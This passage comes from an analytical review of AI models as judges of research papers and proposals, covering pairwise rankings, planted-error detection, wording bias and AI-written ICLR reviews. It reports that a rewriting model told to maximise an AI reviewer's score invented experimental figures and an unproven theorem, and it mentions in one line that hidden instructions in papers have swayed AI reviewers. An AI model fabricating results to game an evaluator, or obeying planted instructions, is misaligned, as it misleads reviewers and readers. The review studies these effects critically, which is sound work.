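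The test against ratings was uneven, because the rating system reviewed each paper three times, while the full ranking used each paper in about 840 comparisons. Averaging hundreds of ratings per paper would also have broken many ties. Zhang and colleagues did not test this, so their results don't separate the benefit of comparing papers from the benefit of collecting more judgments on each one.

Citations are an imperfect standard too. Acceptance makes a paper more visible, which gave ICLR's own choices an advantage. The model's choices did as well without that help, which counts in its favour, but it may have favoured popular topics, which attract citations anyway. Broad research area explains little of the result, since matching ICLR's mix of areas lowered the average by only one citation. *TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025) is much less encouraging. Models compared summaries of papers,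 and the resulting rankings were poor at predicting how fast the papers gathered citations.

### Agreement with ICLR's decisions

The comparisons agreed only weakly with the human reviewers.

| ICLR's decision | Papers | Share that the model also accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Oral | 86 | 52% |
| Spotlight | 363 | 47% |
| Poster | 1,786 | 39% |
| Rejected or withdrawn | 4,923 | 27% |

The model accepted 41% of the papers that ICLR had accepted. Zhang and colleagues call this roughly on par with the NeurIPS 2021 experiment, in which one committee accepted 48% of the papers the other had accepted. But ICLR accepted 31% of the papers in this sample, so choosing the same share at random would have matched 31% of its acceptances, compared with about 23% at NeurIPS. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.14 for the model and ICLR and 0.34 for the two NeurIPS committees.

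The true agreement may be even lower. Konan and colleagues left ICLR 2024 out of their dataset because only the final versions of accepted papers were public. If Zhang and colleagues' model was given those versions, it compared revised accepted papers with rejected papers that may not have been improved in the same way.

The ranking's correlation with average human ratings was also low, at 0.24. Qin and colleagues got about 0.38 on nearly the same set of submissions by having DeepSeek-V3.2 rate papers one at a time. This isn't a clean test of the two methods, because DeepSeek-V3.2 is a newer model and may have seen the decisions in training, but it suggests that the choice of model can matter more than the choice between comparing and scoring.

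### Which papers rose

The model favoured applied work over theory.

| Research area | Accepted by ICLR | Accepted by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Robotics and autonomy | 32% | 56% |
| Societal considerations | 30% | 51% |
| Optimisation | 31% | 12% |
| Learning theory | 50% | 12% |

Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o mini's training data contained more practical material, or that the model could not follow difficult mathematics. If the second explanation is right, a model better at mathematics should show less of this bias.

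The model's highest-ranked papers were also concentrated in fewer institutions. At ICLR 2024, ten institutions produced 37% of them, compared with 27% of the papers that ICLR chose as orals. The input described by Zhang and colleagues did not include a list of authors, so the model may have been responding to topics or a writing style that these institutions share. Some names could also have remained in the extracted text.

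The researchers measured the novelty of each paper's topic by converting its abstract into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and finding the most similar abstract at the same conference. At all five conferences tested, the closest match was more similar for the model's top papers than for the human reviewers' top papers, and the difference was statistically significant at three. This measures how crowded a topic is, which is only part of novelty, so a new solution to a popular problem would count as unoriginal.

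### Counting criticisms instead of choosing

Nguyen and colleagues report a much higher pairwise accuracy, 83%, but their systems never chose between two papers. Each system read the first ten pages of one paper at a time and listed the paper's problems. A pair counted as a success when the weaker paper had drawn more comments, so the 83% is the AUROC of the number of comments.

The best combination of model and review system was GPT-5.5 in OpenAIReview, an open-source system that checks a paper passage by passage. It averaged 22 comments on weaker papers and 16 on stronger ones. Its accuracy depended on how the researchers had defined "weaker" and "stronger".

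| Stronger papers | Weaker papers | Accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average review ratings | Lowest average review ratings | 94% | 80–100% |
| Most citations per year | Rejected and never published | 87% | 69–99% |
| High on awards, citations and ratings | Rejected, never published and rated lowest | 84% | 64–98% |
| Orals, spotlights and award winners | Rejected | 66% | 40–89% |

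The 83% is the average of these four figures. It covers 400 pairs but only 74 different papers, and its confidence interval runs from 73% to 91%. The system got 66% on the row closest to a conference's actual decision, and the margin of error includes the 50% expected from guessing. Even that row leaves out ordinary posters, which make up most accepted papers.

Pairs of papers from opposite extremes of quality are much easier to order than random pairs. Suppose a judge's scores have a correlation of 0.4 with true quality, and both follow a bell curve. The judge would order about 63% of random pairs correctly, but about 86% of pairs with one paper from the top tenth and one from the bottom tenth. A judge with 83% accuracy on extreme pairs may therefore have only a modest ability to tell ordinary submissions apart.

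The experiment shows that criticisms can contain information about a paper's overall quality, even when nobody asks the model for a verdict. This is evidence against Phan and colleagues' claim that AI reviewers apply much the same standard to every paper. Serious comments were informative too. Counting only the comments that GPT-5.5 labelled "major" gave an accuracy of 78%, and counting only the "moderate" ones gave 91%.

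Counting comments is a crude way to judge which paper is better, though. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that a short review may identify a single fatal flaw, and by their measure that paper would look better than one with ten small problems.

### Choosing between research proposals

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose between proposals for AI safety research rather than papers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers on each question. The researchers first scored alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

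The researchers' initial preferences agreed only 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. Baig and colleagues therefore kept only pairs for which one researcher, after discussion, was strongly confident about both proposals and had scored them at least two points apart. They treated that researcher's preference as the correct answer. This left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals.

To estimate human performance, the team compared these answers with scores from researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion, and the two agreed 77% of the time. The pairs were selected for having a clear winner, and people would do worse on a random pair. The best of 19 models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60%, and the worst scored about 41%.

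TASTE also tests whether comparing proposals works better than scoring them one at a time. When Fable 5 scored each proposal separately to two decimal places, the preferred proposal got the higher score in 58% of pairs, compared with the 60% Fable 5 got right by comparing the two directly. Comparison may therefore help little once the scale is fine enough to prevent ties, although a test this small could miss a real advantage.

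Swapping the order of the two proposals also changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points, so the team averaged over both orders to reduce the effect on accuracy.

Fable 5 had particular trouble with proposals that answered the same question. It got 69% right on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If its overall accuracy of 60% comes from the same runs, it got only about a quarter of the other 18 right, so it usually preferred the proposal that the expert had rejected. Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, despite instructions not to focus on this. Removing the question raised the models' accuracy on these 18 pairs by 17 percentage points.

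### What 92 pairs can show

The standard error of a proportion p measured on n independent pairs is √(p(1 − p)/n). For Fable 5 this is √(0.6 × 0.4/92), or 5.1 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 50% to 70%. The human estimate, from 85 pairs, has an interval of about 68% to 86%. If the two estimates are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 17-point gap is about 4 to 30 points. The experts probably did better than the best model, but it is unclear by how much.

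These intervals are too narrow because the pairs aren't independent. Each proposal appears in nearly four pairs on average, and some appear in ten, so one misjudged proposal can cause several errors. If the 92 pairs contained only as much information as 50 independent ones, Fable 5's interval would be 46% to 74%.

Picking the best of many models adds to the uncertainty. If 19 models had consistent opinions unrelated to the experts' or to each other's, the worst would be expected to score about 40% on 92 independent pairs and the best about 60%, which is almost exactly the range the team found. There is some evidence that Fable 5's score was more than luck. It rose from 48% to 60% as the model did more reasoning, and the model's accuracy when scoring proposals one at a time rose from 46% to 58%, although both tests used the same 92 pairs.

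Baig and colleagues note that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on TASTE, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. When Sarah Wang reran the benchmark in November for *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026), two newer models scored near chance and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. On 92 independent pairs, a model would have to get 36 or fewer right (39%) to be clearly below chance. A score that low would mean the model consistently preferred something the experts disliked, perhaps a close match to the question.

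### Why proposals are different from papers

A reviewer of a finished paper can check whether its results support its claims, but a judge of proposals has to predict whether the research will work. Different expectations, for instance about how well a technique would generalise, accounted for 23% of the experts' disagreements, more than any other cause. Another 21% came from weighing importance, novelty and feasibility differently.

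Papers also differ in simple features such as length, from which Konan and colleagues correctly predicted 61% of ICLR decisions. The TASTE proposals probably differ less in these features, because they all came from one model and went through the same polishing. A model could therefore do poorly on TASTE and still rank conference submissions fairly well, partly by using such features rather than judging the research.

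The standard of correctness is also weaker for proposals. Verdicts on papers can be checked against acceptance decisions and citations, but each TASTE answer rests on one expert's opinion, and the benchmark did not track how the research turned out. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, where *TASTE* was also posted, worked out that the experts had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion. The commenter doubted that this was long enough to form a considered opinion, and raised the same objection to the models, which reasoned only briefly and could not search the web.

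## Papers with errors planted in them

Planting a known flaw in a paper tests a model without relying on anyone's opinion of the research. The model reviews both the original and the altered copy, which share a topic, length and layout, so none of these can explain a difference in the verdicts. The papers should be recent, because a model that has memorized the original text might spot the change without checking anything.

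A model can mention a planted error in its written review, give the altered paper a lower score than the original, or both. Only the lower score shows that the error affected the model's verdict, since a model could list a fatal error among its minor comments and still rate the paper highly. Researchers have mostly measured whether the review mentions the error.

### Sensitivity and specificity

Sensitivity is the share of flawed papers that a judge flags, and specificity is the share of sound papers that it doesn't flag. If a judge flags 14 of 20 flawed papers and 8 of 80 sound ones, its sensitivity is 70% and its specificity is 90%. The false-positive rate is the remaining 10%. If flagging a paper means rejecting it, sensitivity corresponds to reject recall and specificity to accept recall, except that papers are classified by whether they have a known flaw instead of by the conference's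 decision.

Both measures are necessary, since a judge that flags every paper has a sensitivity of 100%. When a paper contains several planted errors, researchers usually report the share of errors found, called the detection rate or recall. This differs from the share of flawed papers flagged, because finding one serious error may be enough to reject a paper.

### Are published articles sound?

In October 2026, Hamroun published a test of four models on 200 articles that had appeared that year in 20 leading journals. The models recommended major revision or rejection in 75.6% of their 800 reviews. If every article were sound, their specificity would be 24.4%.

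*Potential and limitations of a large language model in the statistical review* describes the published literature as full of statistical problems, from simple miscalculations to misused methods, so some of the 800 recommendations could have been right. But editors at leading journals had already judged these articles good enough to print, and it is hard to believe that three-quarters of them needed another major revision.

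The differences between the models are more informative because they don't depend on how many articles were sound. One model recommended major revision or rejection for 17.5% of the articles, and another did so for all of them. If each reviewed all 200 articles, these two disagreed about 165, and on each of those one or the other was wrong. The other two models averaged about 92%, so the overall figure of 75.6% doesn't describe any of the four well.

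The models detected between 17% and 60.5% of the flaws that Hamroun planted. Even the model that was harsh on every article must have missed at least 39.5% of them, so its harshness didn't show that it had found the flaws. A planted flaw could also only have worsened its recommendation from major revision to rejection.

### How many planted errors models find

Nguyen and colleagues planted errors in 74 papers from eight fields, including econometrics and genomics. One language model proposed the errors, and another discarded any that looked like typos or weren't wrong. A reviewing system got credit only if its comment quoted the altered passage and explained the planted error. The table gives detection rates on the 24 papers that the most expensive models also reviewed.

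| | All errors | Experimental design | False claims | Faulty reasoning | Small mathematical edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in OpenAIReview | 71.6% | 85.2% | 83.3% | 70.0% | 47.3% |
| GPT-5.5 with a single prompt | 59.8% | 67.0% | 67.0% | 60.0% | 45.8% |
| Reviewer3 | 26.5% | 35.4% | 28.1% | 10.0% | 18.8% |

Combining the errors found by all six models in OpenAIReview raised the detection rate to 83.3%. Nguyen and colleagues checked 40 of the planted errors by hand and judged 33 valid, five ambiguous and two not errors, so even a perfect reviewer might not reach 100%.

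Reviewer3 found few of the planted errors. It gives only a handful of high-priority comments per paper, which limits how many errors it can catch. A low detection rate doesn't necessarily mean poor judgement of the whole paper, since Reviewer3's comment counts had separated stronger from weaker papers about as well as OpenAIReview's.

These systems return comments and no score, so the test can't show whether an error would have changed a verdict. The same limitation applies to *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, for which Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning preprints that appeared after the models' training data ended. The errors were subtle, clear or blatant, and concerned citations, numbers, mathematics or general matters such as a contradiction between the abstract and the body. Most systems detected more of the blatant errors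 than the subtle ones.

Models differed widely in how many errors they found. When asked in one sentence to write a referee report on the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. Much longer instructions raised Gemini to 37.3% but hardly helped GPT-5.5. Zubeldia and colleagues' own system, Skepthical, found 70.6%. It checks mathematics with computer algebra, runs code to check numbers, and reads the cited papers. On the machine-learning papers, GPT-5.5 with the long instructions found 81.1% and Skepthical found 76.7%, which was not a significant difference.

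Training a model to write like a reviewer evidently isn't enough to make it good at finding errors. OpenReviewer-8B, a small model trained on about 79,000 conference reviews, found less than 3% of the errors in either field. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, whose scores agree with a human's about as well as another human's do, found 40.7% of those in the astrophysics papers.

For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. GPT-5.5 caught the most, 71, and Reviewer3 the fewest, 30. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak deleted the preregistration details and the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures. Nothing on the page looks wrong after such a deletion, though a careful reader should ask about unreported measures.

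The best results on Litvak's papers, Nguyen and colleagues' papers and the astrophysics preprints are all close to 71%. This is probably a coincidence, because a detection rate depends on the errors as much as on the model. Litvak's first set of errors was so easy that the models found nearly all of them, so Litvak made harder ones. Nobody knows how closely any of these sets resembles the mistakes in ordinary submissions.

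### Models and people on clinical trials

Brian and colleagues (2026) compared 15 models with human reviewers, in a preprint that Li discusses. They extended a 2008 experiment in which 607 reviewers read clinical trial reports without knowing that the reports contained planted errors, such as faulty randomisation. According to Geekweek Interia's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*, a Polish news report, the reviewers found 27% of the errors and the models found 53% to 96%, with Claude Opus 5.5 doing best.

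The models could have seen the 2008 material in training, so the team added trials published in 2026 with the same 14 types of error (Гоменюк, 2026, *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях*, a Russian news report). Opus 5.5 found 99% of the errors in the newer trials, so memory is unlikely to explain its result. Two other models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, compared the reviews with a fixed answer key. Both come from the same company as Opus 5.5, which could have raised its score slightly, although the fixed key limits the effect of any bias.

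Opus 5.5 is newer than the models in the other tests, which may partly explain the higher rate. The planted errors may also have been more familiar, since faulty randomisation and missing ethical approval are standard checks in a clinical trial.

Judging human reviewers by how many errors they list is somewhat unfair, because a reviewer who has found two fatal flaws already has grounds to reject the paper and little reason to list seven more. But this can't excuse every miss. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* cites an experiment in which reviewers found an average of three of nine significant errors, and nearly a quarter found one or none.

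The scores count the errors each review mentioned, not whether it recommended accepting the paper. A model that found 96% of the errors could still have recommended accepting the trial reports, even if a reviewer who found 27% rejected them all.

### Does the score fall?

*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) came closer to testing the verdict, because every review included a score from 1 to 10. Two open models that can read images, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, reviewed 165 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. Alharbi also planted 145 errors in 55 of the papers, making sure that each one contradicted evidence elsewhere in the same paper.

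The two models detected 12.1% of the errors, and 22.2% when they were also instructed to check claims against the results, tables and figures. Neither noticed any of the reversed trends, such as a claim that accuracy fell when the tables showed it rising. Both models are much weaker than the best current ones, so these rates are weak evidence of how well Opus 5.5 or GPT-5.5 would do.

Alharbi compared scores for clean papers with human ratings. For the altered copies, Alharbi reported error detection but not whether their scores fell. The results for the clean papers give reason to doubt that the altered copies' scores would have fallen much.

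| Group of papers | Average human rating | Models' average scores, text only |
|---|---|---|
| Clear rejects | 3.4 | 7.0–7.2 |
| Borderline | 5.4 | 7.0–7.2 |
| Clear accepts | 6.8 | 7.0–7.2 |

A gap of 3.4 points in human ratings moved the models' scores by at most 0.2, so one altered sentence would probably barely change them. When given the figures, the models detected fewer errors but gave higher scores.

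Qwen also acted as an editor, reading each paper and its reviews before accepting or rejecting it. Its decisions matched ICLR's 60.6% of the time, the same rate as a rule that accepted every paper with an average score of at least 6. With scores this high, that rule would accept almost every paper. Accepting all 165 papers would also give 60.6% agreement if ICLR had accepted 100 of them.

The narrow range of scores also weakens Alharbi's finding that author identity made little difference. Qwen gave papers an average of 7.43 with no authors named, 7.44 with prestigious affiliations and 7.38 with invented, obscure affiliations. Pixtral's averages differed just as little. But in Pataranutaporn and colleagues' economics experiment, all four models gave higher ratings to papers from MIT. Alharbi's models may be less biased, but their scores also hardly changed with the quality of the paper.

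A proper test of the score would need repeated runs, because a score can fall by chance. Suppose a flaw should lower a paper's score by 3 points out of 100. If run-to-run errors follow a bell curve with the standard deviation of 2.8 points that Georgantas measured for a one-paragraph prompt, the altered copy would score lower than the clean one in only about 78% of single comparisons. Averaging ten runs of each copy would raise this to about 99%. The score should also fall more for a serious flaw, such as a reversed conclusion, than for a typo, and Zubeldia and colleagues' three levels of severity would suit a test of this.

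A lower score doesn't prove that the model noticed the planted flaw. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) planted 553 faults in a set of research claims paired with their evidence, then tested language models on them. The models identified about 60% of the faults, and missed many of the rest because they found a different problem instead. In one case, the planted fault was a mismatch between 29.8 and 30.8, but the model objected to 10.9 and 11.0. It could reach the right verdict this way for a reason unrelated to the fault, so the fairest test checks both the score and the explanation.

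### False alarms when serious errors are rare

The reliability of a model's warning that a paper contains an error, like that of its "accept", depends on the base rate. The table shows how a model with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 90% would classify 1,000 papers.

| Papers with a serious error | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 140 | 80 | 64% |
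| 50 | 35 | 95 | 27% |
| 10 | 7 | 99 | 7% |

When only ten papers are seriously flawed, catching more of them hardly raises the share of alarms that are correct. Even if all ten were caught, that share would be only 9%. Raising specificity from 90% to 99% would increase it from 7% to 41%.

Planted-error tests often measure only the share of planted errors a system catches. In Litvak's test, the best system made 512 comments on ten papers and caught 71 planted errors. Most of the other comments, about 44 per paper, were about something else, and nobody checked whether they were right. The systems that caught more errors also tended to make more comments.

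Zubeldia and colleagues measured false alarms by having the systems also review copies without planted errors. Because those copies might still contain errors of their own, language models and software checked each definite complaint, consulting the cited papers when the complaint was about a citation. Most systems had a false-positive rate below 10%, and complaints about mathematics were the main source of false alarms.

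Even when few comments are false alarms, many sound papers can receive one. If each review has 19 comments, and each comment has an independent 2% chance of wrongly alleging a serious error, 32% of sound papers will receive at least one such allegation.

Users of OpenAIReview's public website voted for 407 comments and against 283. A language model classified 109 of the 283 as false alarms. Users voted on only 2.5% of all comments, so the votes don't provide a reliable estimate of the false-alarm rate.

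### Real mistakes

Language models often both write the planted errors and look for them. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that language models may detect such errors easily, which would make detection rates too high.

Papers that authors have withdrawn contain real mistakes rather than planted ones. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tested several reviewing systems on such papers and suggests that planted errors may be easier to detect. The comparison is imperfect because the systems were designed for machine-learning conferences, while most of the withdrawn papers were in theoretical mathematics and physics.

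Real mistakes also lack a precise description to check reviews against. One author's explanation mentioned only "a flaw in Lemma 9". A reviewing system had criticised Lemma 9, but the language model that checked the reviews didn't count this as an exact match. The researchers therefore added a looser standard that accepted similar criticisms.

### Why finding errors isn't enough

Planting errors can't test whether a model recognises when a sound paper answers an unimportant question or repeats earlier findings. Lu and colleagues' correctness scores, which predicted publication in finance, don't measure this either.

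In Nguyen and colleagues' study, people and AI systems tended to comment on different aspects of conference papers. Human reviewers wrote 39% of all comments but 80% of those about the paper as a whole, such as its novelty. The AI systems wrote more about particular claims, experiments and equations. Li accepts that AI is good at spotting errors, but argues that tests using errors planted in clinical trials have little in common with ordinary reviewing in the life sciences.

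Zhang and Abernethy (2025), who also tested models on withdrawn papers, propose using the models as quality checkers instead of asking them to review papers as people do. A checker only has to find errors, while a judge also has to decide how much each one matters. An author can correct a wrong sign in an afternoon if the conclusion doesn't depend on it, but a faulty control group may require rerunning the experiment. A model that deducted the same number of points for both could detect every error and still rank the papers badly.

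## Papers rewritten by AI without new science

Baumann and colleagues rewrote 60 randomly chosen ICLR 2026 papers without doing any new research, to see whether their scores would go up. They call such rewriting "paper laundering". The test is the opposite of planting an error, which makes a paper worse while barely changing how it reads.

An AI reviewer wrote a review of each paper and scored it from 1 to 10. The researchers then gave a rewriting model the paper's LaTeX source, the review and the score, and told it to produce a version that would get a 10. The rewriter had to keep every figure and table and roughly the same length, but it could add references. The AI reviewer then scored the new version, which nobody had checked. Each rewrite cost about $0.25.

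Baumann and colleagues tried four sets of rewriting instructions, one of which asked for phrasing that would bias an AI reviewer. They tested each with two rewriters (GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4) and three reviewers (GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5). Scores rose by 0.45 points on average across the 24 combinations, and the rise was statistically significant in nearly all of them. The GPT reviewers tended to raise their scores more than Claude did, perhaps because models tend to favour text from their own family.

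A rise of 0.45 points could move a paper past many others, because AI scores for good and bad papers are often close together. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, found that GPT-4o gave nearly every paper in a sample from ICLR 2025 a 6 or a 7, whatever human reviewers thought of it.

### Is the rewritten paper better?

Clear writing has value, and the AI reviewer's instructions included clarity as a criterion. A paper that becomes easier to follow deserves a somewhat higher score, so part of the 0.45 may be fair.

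Baumann and colleagues accept that AI can make papers more readable. They reply that these rewrites added no experiments and catered to an AI reviewer's preferences. No author had checked the result either, although conferences hold authors responsible for everything in their papers. They also worry that papers will come to sound alike. On an automated measure, the average similarity between papers' abstracts and introductions rose from 0.497 to 0.529. (They report 6,903 pairs of papers, but 60 papers make only 1,770, so it is unclear exactly what they compared.)

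To find out what the rewriter had changed, they counted the words it added and removed.

| Kind of word | Added per paper | Removed per paper | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedging ("may", "suggests") | 52.4 | 29.4 | +23.0 |
| Emphasis ("strong", "robust") | 33.5 | 23.0 | +10.5 |
| Transitions ("however", "therefore") | 43.9 | 47.1 | -3.2 |
| Academic filler ("novel", "framework") | 218.9 | 223.7 | -4.8 |

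They summarise this as 78% more hedging and 45% more emphasis. Those percentages compare the words added with the words removed, not with the total in the paper. The net effect is about 33 extra hedging or emphasis words in up to nine pages of main text. The counts show that the tone changed, but they can't show that this raised the scores. A paper could also become clearer without any change in these counts.

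Baumann and colleagues inspected five rewritten papers, chosen at random from those whose score had risen by at least one point. Most edits were stylistic, such as a more confident abstract. But one paper had gained an experiment with invented accuracy figures and another a theorem without a proof, which made both papers worse despite their higher scores.

The instructions encouraged this kind of fabrication by telling the rewriter to resolve every complaint and add missing comparisons, even though it could not run experiments. The 0.45 rise therefore combines the effects of clearer writing, a change of tone, answers to the reviewer's objections and made-up results, in unknown proportions. If experts had scored both versions of each paper blind, their scores would have shown how much of the rise was deserved, but the study did not include this comparison.

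### Confident and cautious wording

*Style over Substance?*, by Macharla Vasu and colleagues, isolates the effect of wording more carefully. They had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 ICLR 2026 papers, half of them accepted, in four styles: native English, non-native English, confident and cautious. The instructions forbade changes to claims, results, numbers or citations, and even the non-native versions had to be grammatical. In one of their examples, a rewrite "preserves" a paper's content in the confident version and should do so "as far as possible" in the cautious one.

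Six AI reviewers scored each version separately. The second and third columns give the share of papers for which each version scored higher. The remaining papers were ties.

| AI reviewer | Native / non-native scored higher | Confident / cautious scored higher | Mean score, original | Mean score, confident | Mean score, cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 17% / 14% | 20% / 8% | 3.55 | 3.62 | 3.48 |
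| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19% / 21% | 40% / 6% | 4.68 | 4.58 | 4.17 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 33% / 32% | 36% / 27% | 5.29 | 4.74 | 4.52 |
| Gemma 3 | 24% / 19% | 52% / 9% | 7.12 | 7.24 | 6.73 |
| Qwen3 VL | 19% / 17% | 36% / 10% | 8.02 | 8.02 | 7.71 |
| GLM 4.7 | 37% / 34% | 55% / 19% | 6.28 | 6.12 | 5.34 |

None of the models significantly preferred native to non-native English in its overall score. Four gave the native versions slightly higher marks for clarity, the score that language should affect. When the researchers told the reviewers to give style substantial weight, GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini clearly preferred the native versions, so the versions did differ enough for models to notice. Human reviewers may be less fair. Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite an experiment with preliminary evidence that people rate the same research lower when the English sounds non-native.

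All six models rated the confident versions higher than the cautious ones. With a cut-off of 4.5, Claude accepted 21.0% of papers only in their confident version and 2.8% only in their cautious version. Some of these differences are noise, since Claude also changed its decision on 16% of papers between native and non-native English. But those changes went about equally in both directions, whereas confident wording raised Claude's acceptance rate by 18 percentage points.

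Most of this effect seems to be a penalty for hedging. The original papers had 1.5 hedging words per thousand, the confident versions 0.8 and the cautious ones 13.6. Only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 scored the confident versions significantly above the originals, by about 0.1 points, while Claude and Gemini scored them below. Claude and Gemini also gave the native and non-native versions lower average scores than the originals, so something else about the rewriting may have lowered their scores, possibly that the instructions removed all references to appendices.

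Further tests on GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini also suggest that hedging lowers scores. Adding hedges to the confident versions lowered all three models' scores, and adding emphatic words to the cautious versions lowered them further. Very cautious writing could therefore reduce a paper's score considerably, but an author who writes normally would gain little from sounding more confident.

All six models gave the confident versions better marks for the evidence itself, although the results were identical in both versions. A hedge often signals weak evidence, so a reviewer has some reason to trust "appears to improve" less than "improves". A reviewer who had checked the results would have had less need to rely on the wording.

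In the laundering experiment, scores rose even though hedging increased. The two teams used different word lists, but hedging is unlikely to have caused that rise. It more plausibly came from the rewriter's other changes, including its answers to the reviewer's complaints.

A model can be sensitive to wording and still have some ability to tell better papers from worse ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the most lopsided preference for confident over cautious versions, but it separated the accepted originals from the rejected ones with an AUROC of 0.71.

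Hidden instructions in papers have also swayed AI reviewers.

### AI-written reviews at ICLR 2026

Pangram, which sells software for detecting AI-generated text, classified 15,899 reviews at ICLR 2026, or 21%, as fully AI-generated. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reports that the software classified none of the ICLR 2022 reviews, which predate ChatGPT, as fully AI-generated. Baumann and colleagues looked at 58 reviews that authors had publicly accused of being AI-written and found that Pangram had flagged 50 of them.

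Fully AI-generated reviews at ICLR had an average score of 4.4, compared with 4.1 for fully human ones, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025). Emi concludes that reviewers were letting AI judge the papers, because using it only to polish their own opinions shouldn't change the average. Some probably were, but in the laundering study's sample, GPT-5.1 and Claude gave average scores of 7.3 and 6.1 to papers that human reviewers rated 4.3. If ICLR reviewers had routinely copied scores like those, the gap would have been far wider than 0.3. Many may have chosen the rating themselves or asked for a harsh review, so the ratings in AI-written reviews probably reflect a mixture of human and AI judgement.

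Sharma and colleagues also found that reviewers whose text showed signs of AI assistance still distinguished good papers from bad, which GPT-4o alone did not. However, these reviewers rated weak papers 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than other reviewers did.

Sharma and colleagues then asked whether AI-assisted reviewers favour AI-assisted papers. When they compared AI-assisted and human reviews of the same papers, the AI-assisted reviews' extra generosity towards AI-assisted papers was only 0.10 points, just short of statistical significance. Without matching reviews by paper, AI-assisted reviews were 0.63 points more generous than human reviews to AI-assisted papers and 0.25 points more generous to others, a difference of 0.38. Weak papers were more likely to be AI-assisted, and AI-assisted reviewers were lenient towards weak papers in general.

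Emi found that papers with more AI-generated text got lower scores at ICLR 2026. This is compatible with the laundering result, because authors who rely heavily on AI may have weaker research to begin with, and an AI rewrite could still raise the score an AI reviewer gives to any one of their papers.

### Errors that AI reviewers share

A conference could average several AI scores to make them more reliable, but this works well only if the reviewers make different mistakes. Baumann and colleagues measured how closely different reviewers' scores agreed.

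| Scores compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 60 papers | 0.49 |
| One of these models and one human reviewer, same papers | 0.15 |
| Two human reviewers, same papers | 0.14 |
| Two human reviewers, all ICLR 2026 papers | 0.18 |

Two human reviewers, rating before the rebuttal, agreed with each other no better, so the 0.15 doesn't show that the models are worse than a human reviewer. The difference between AI and human reviewers appears when their scores are combined.

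Suppose every AI reviewer has a correlation of 0.15 with a human reviewer and 0.49 with every other AI reviewer. The average of k AI scores then has a correlation with the human rating of

0.15 × √(k / (1 + (k − 1) × 0.49))

As the number of AI reviewers, k, grows, this rises toward a limit of 0.15/√0.49, or 0.21. The same formula applies to human reviewers, with 0.14 replacing both 0.15 and 0.49.

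| Number of scores averaged | AI reviewers' correlation with another human | Human reviewers' correlation with another human |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| No limit | 0.21 | 0.37 |

By this calculation, three human reviewers predict another human's rating as well as an unlimited number of AI reviewers would. The figures are rough because, with 60 papers, the true correlation between the two models could be from about 0.27 to 0.66. At the lower end, the ceiling for AI reviewers would be 0.29. Adding a different model would help more than running the same one again, and would raise the ceiling if the new model made different mistakes from the first two.

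If human ratings consist of a common signal plus independent errors, each AI score has a correlation of about 0.40 with that signal (0.15/√0.14). That signal alone would make two AI scores correlate at only 0.16. The other 0.33 of their correlation comes from something the models share with each other but not with the human reviewers. It could be a real aspect of quality that people overlook, but Baumann and colleagues think biases from similar training data are more likely.

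They also argue that shared errors make a review system easier to exploit. Learning one human reviewer's tastes helps an author little with the next, but their rewriting method raised scores from all three AI reviewers.

### Which ratings predicted the decision

For the 8,015 ICLR 2026 papers with both human and AI reviews, the average human rating predicted decisions better than the average AI rating, with an AUROC of 0.82 against 0.71. But the human average usually combined more reviews, since human reviews were about four times as common.

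Baumann and colleagues partly correct for this in an appendix. On the 1,850 papers with at least two reviews of each kind, the AUROC was 0.80 for human ratings and 0.75 for AI ratings, so the gap fell from 0.11 to 0.05. The number of reviews can still differ, because a paper with two AI reviews could have three human ones. The comparison also leaves out most of the 8,015 papers.

Area chairs may have widened the gap. ICLR ran two detectors on all its reviews, told area chairs which reviews both detectors had flagged as entirely AI-generated, and asked them to consider this when judging the reviews' quality. If area chairs gave the ratings in flagged reviews less weight, those ratings would predict decisions less well even if they were as sound as the others.

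Comparing single reviews avoids the problem of unequal numbers of reviews. Sharma and colleagues found that 77.7% of human ratings at ICLR 2024 and 2025 fell on the same side of the acceptance threshold as the final decision, compared with 73.8% of ratings from AI-assisted reviews. AI-written reviews are probably somewhat less informative than human ones, but the difference is smaller than the figures of 0.82 and 0.71 imply.

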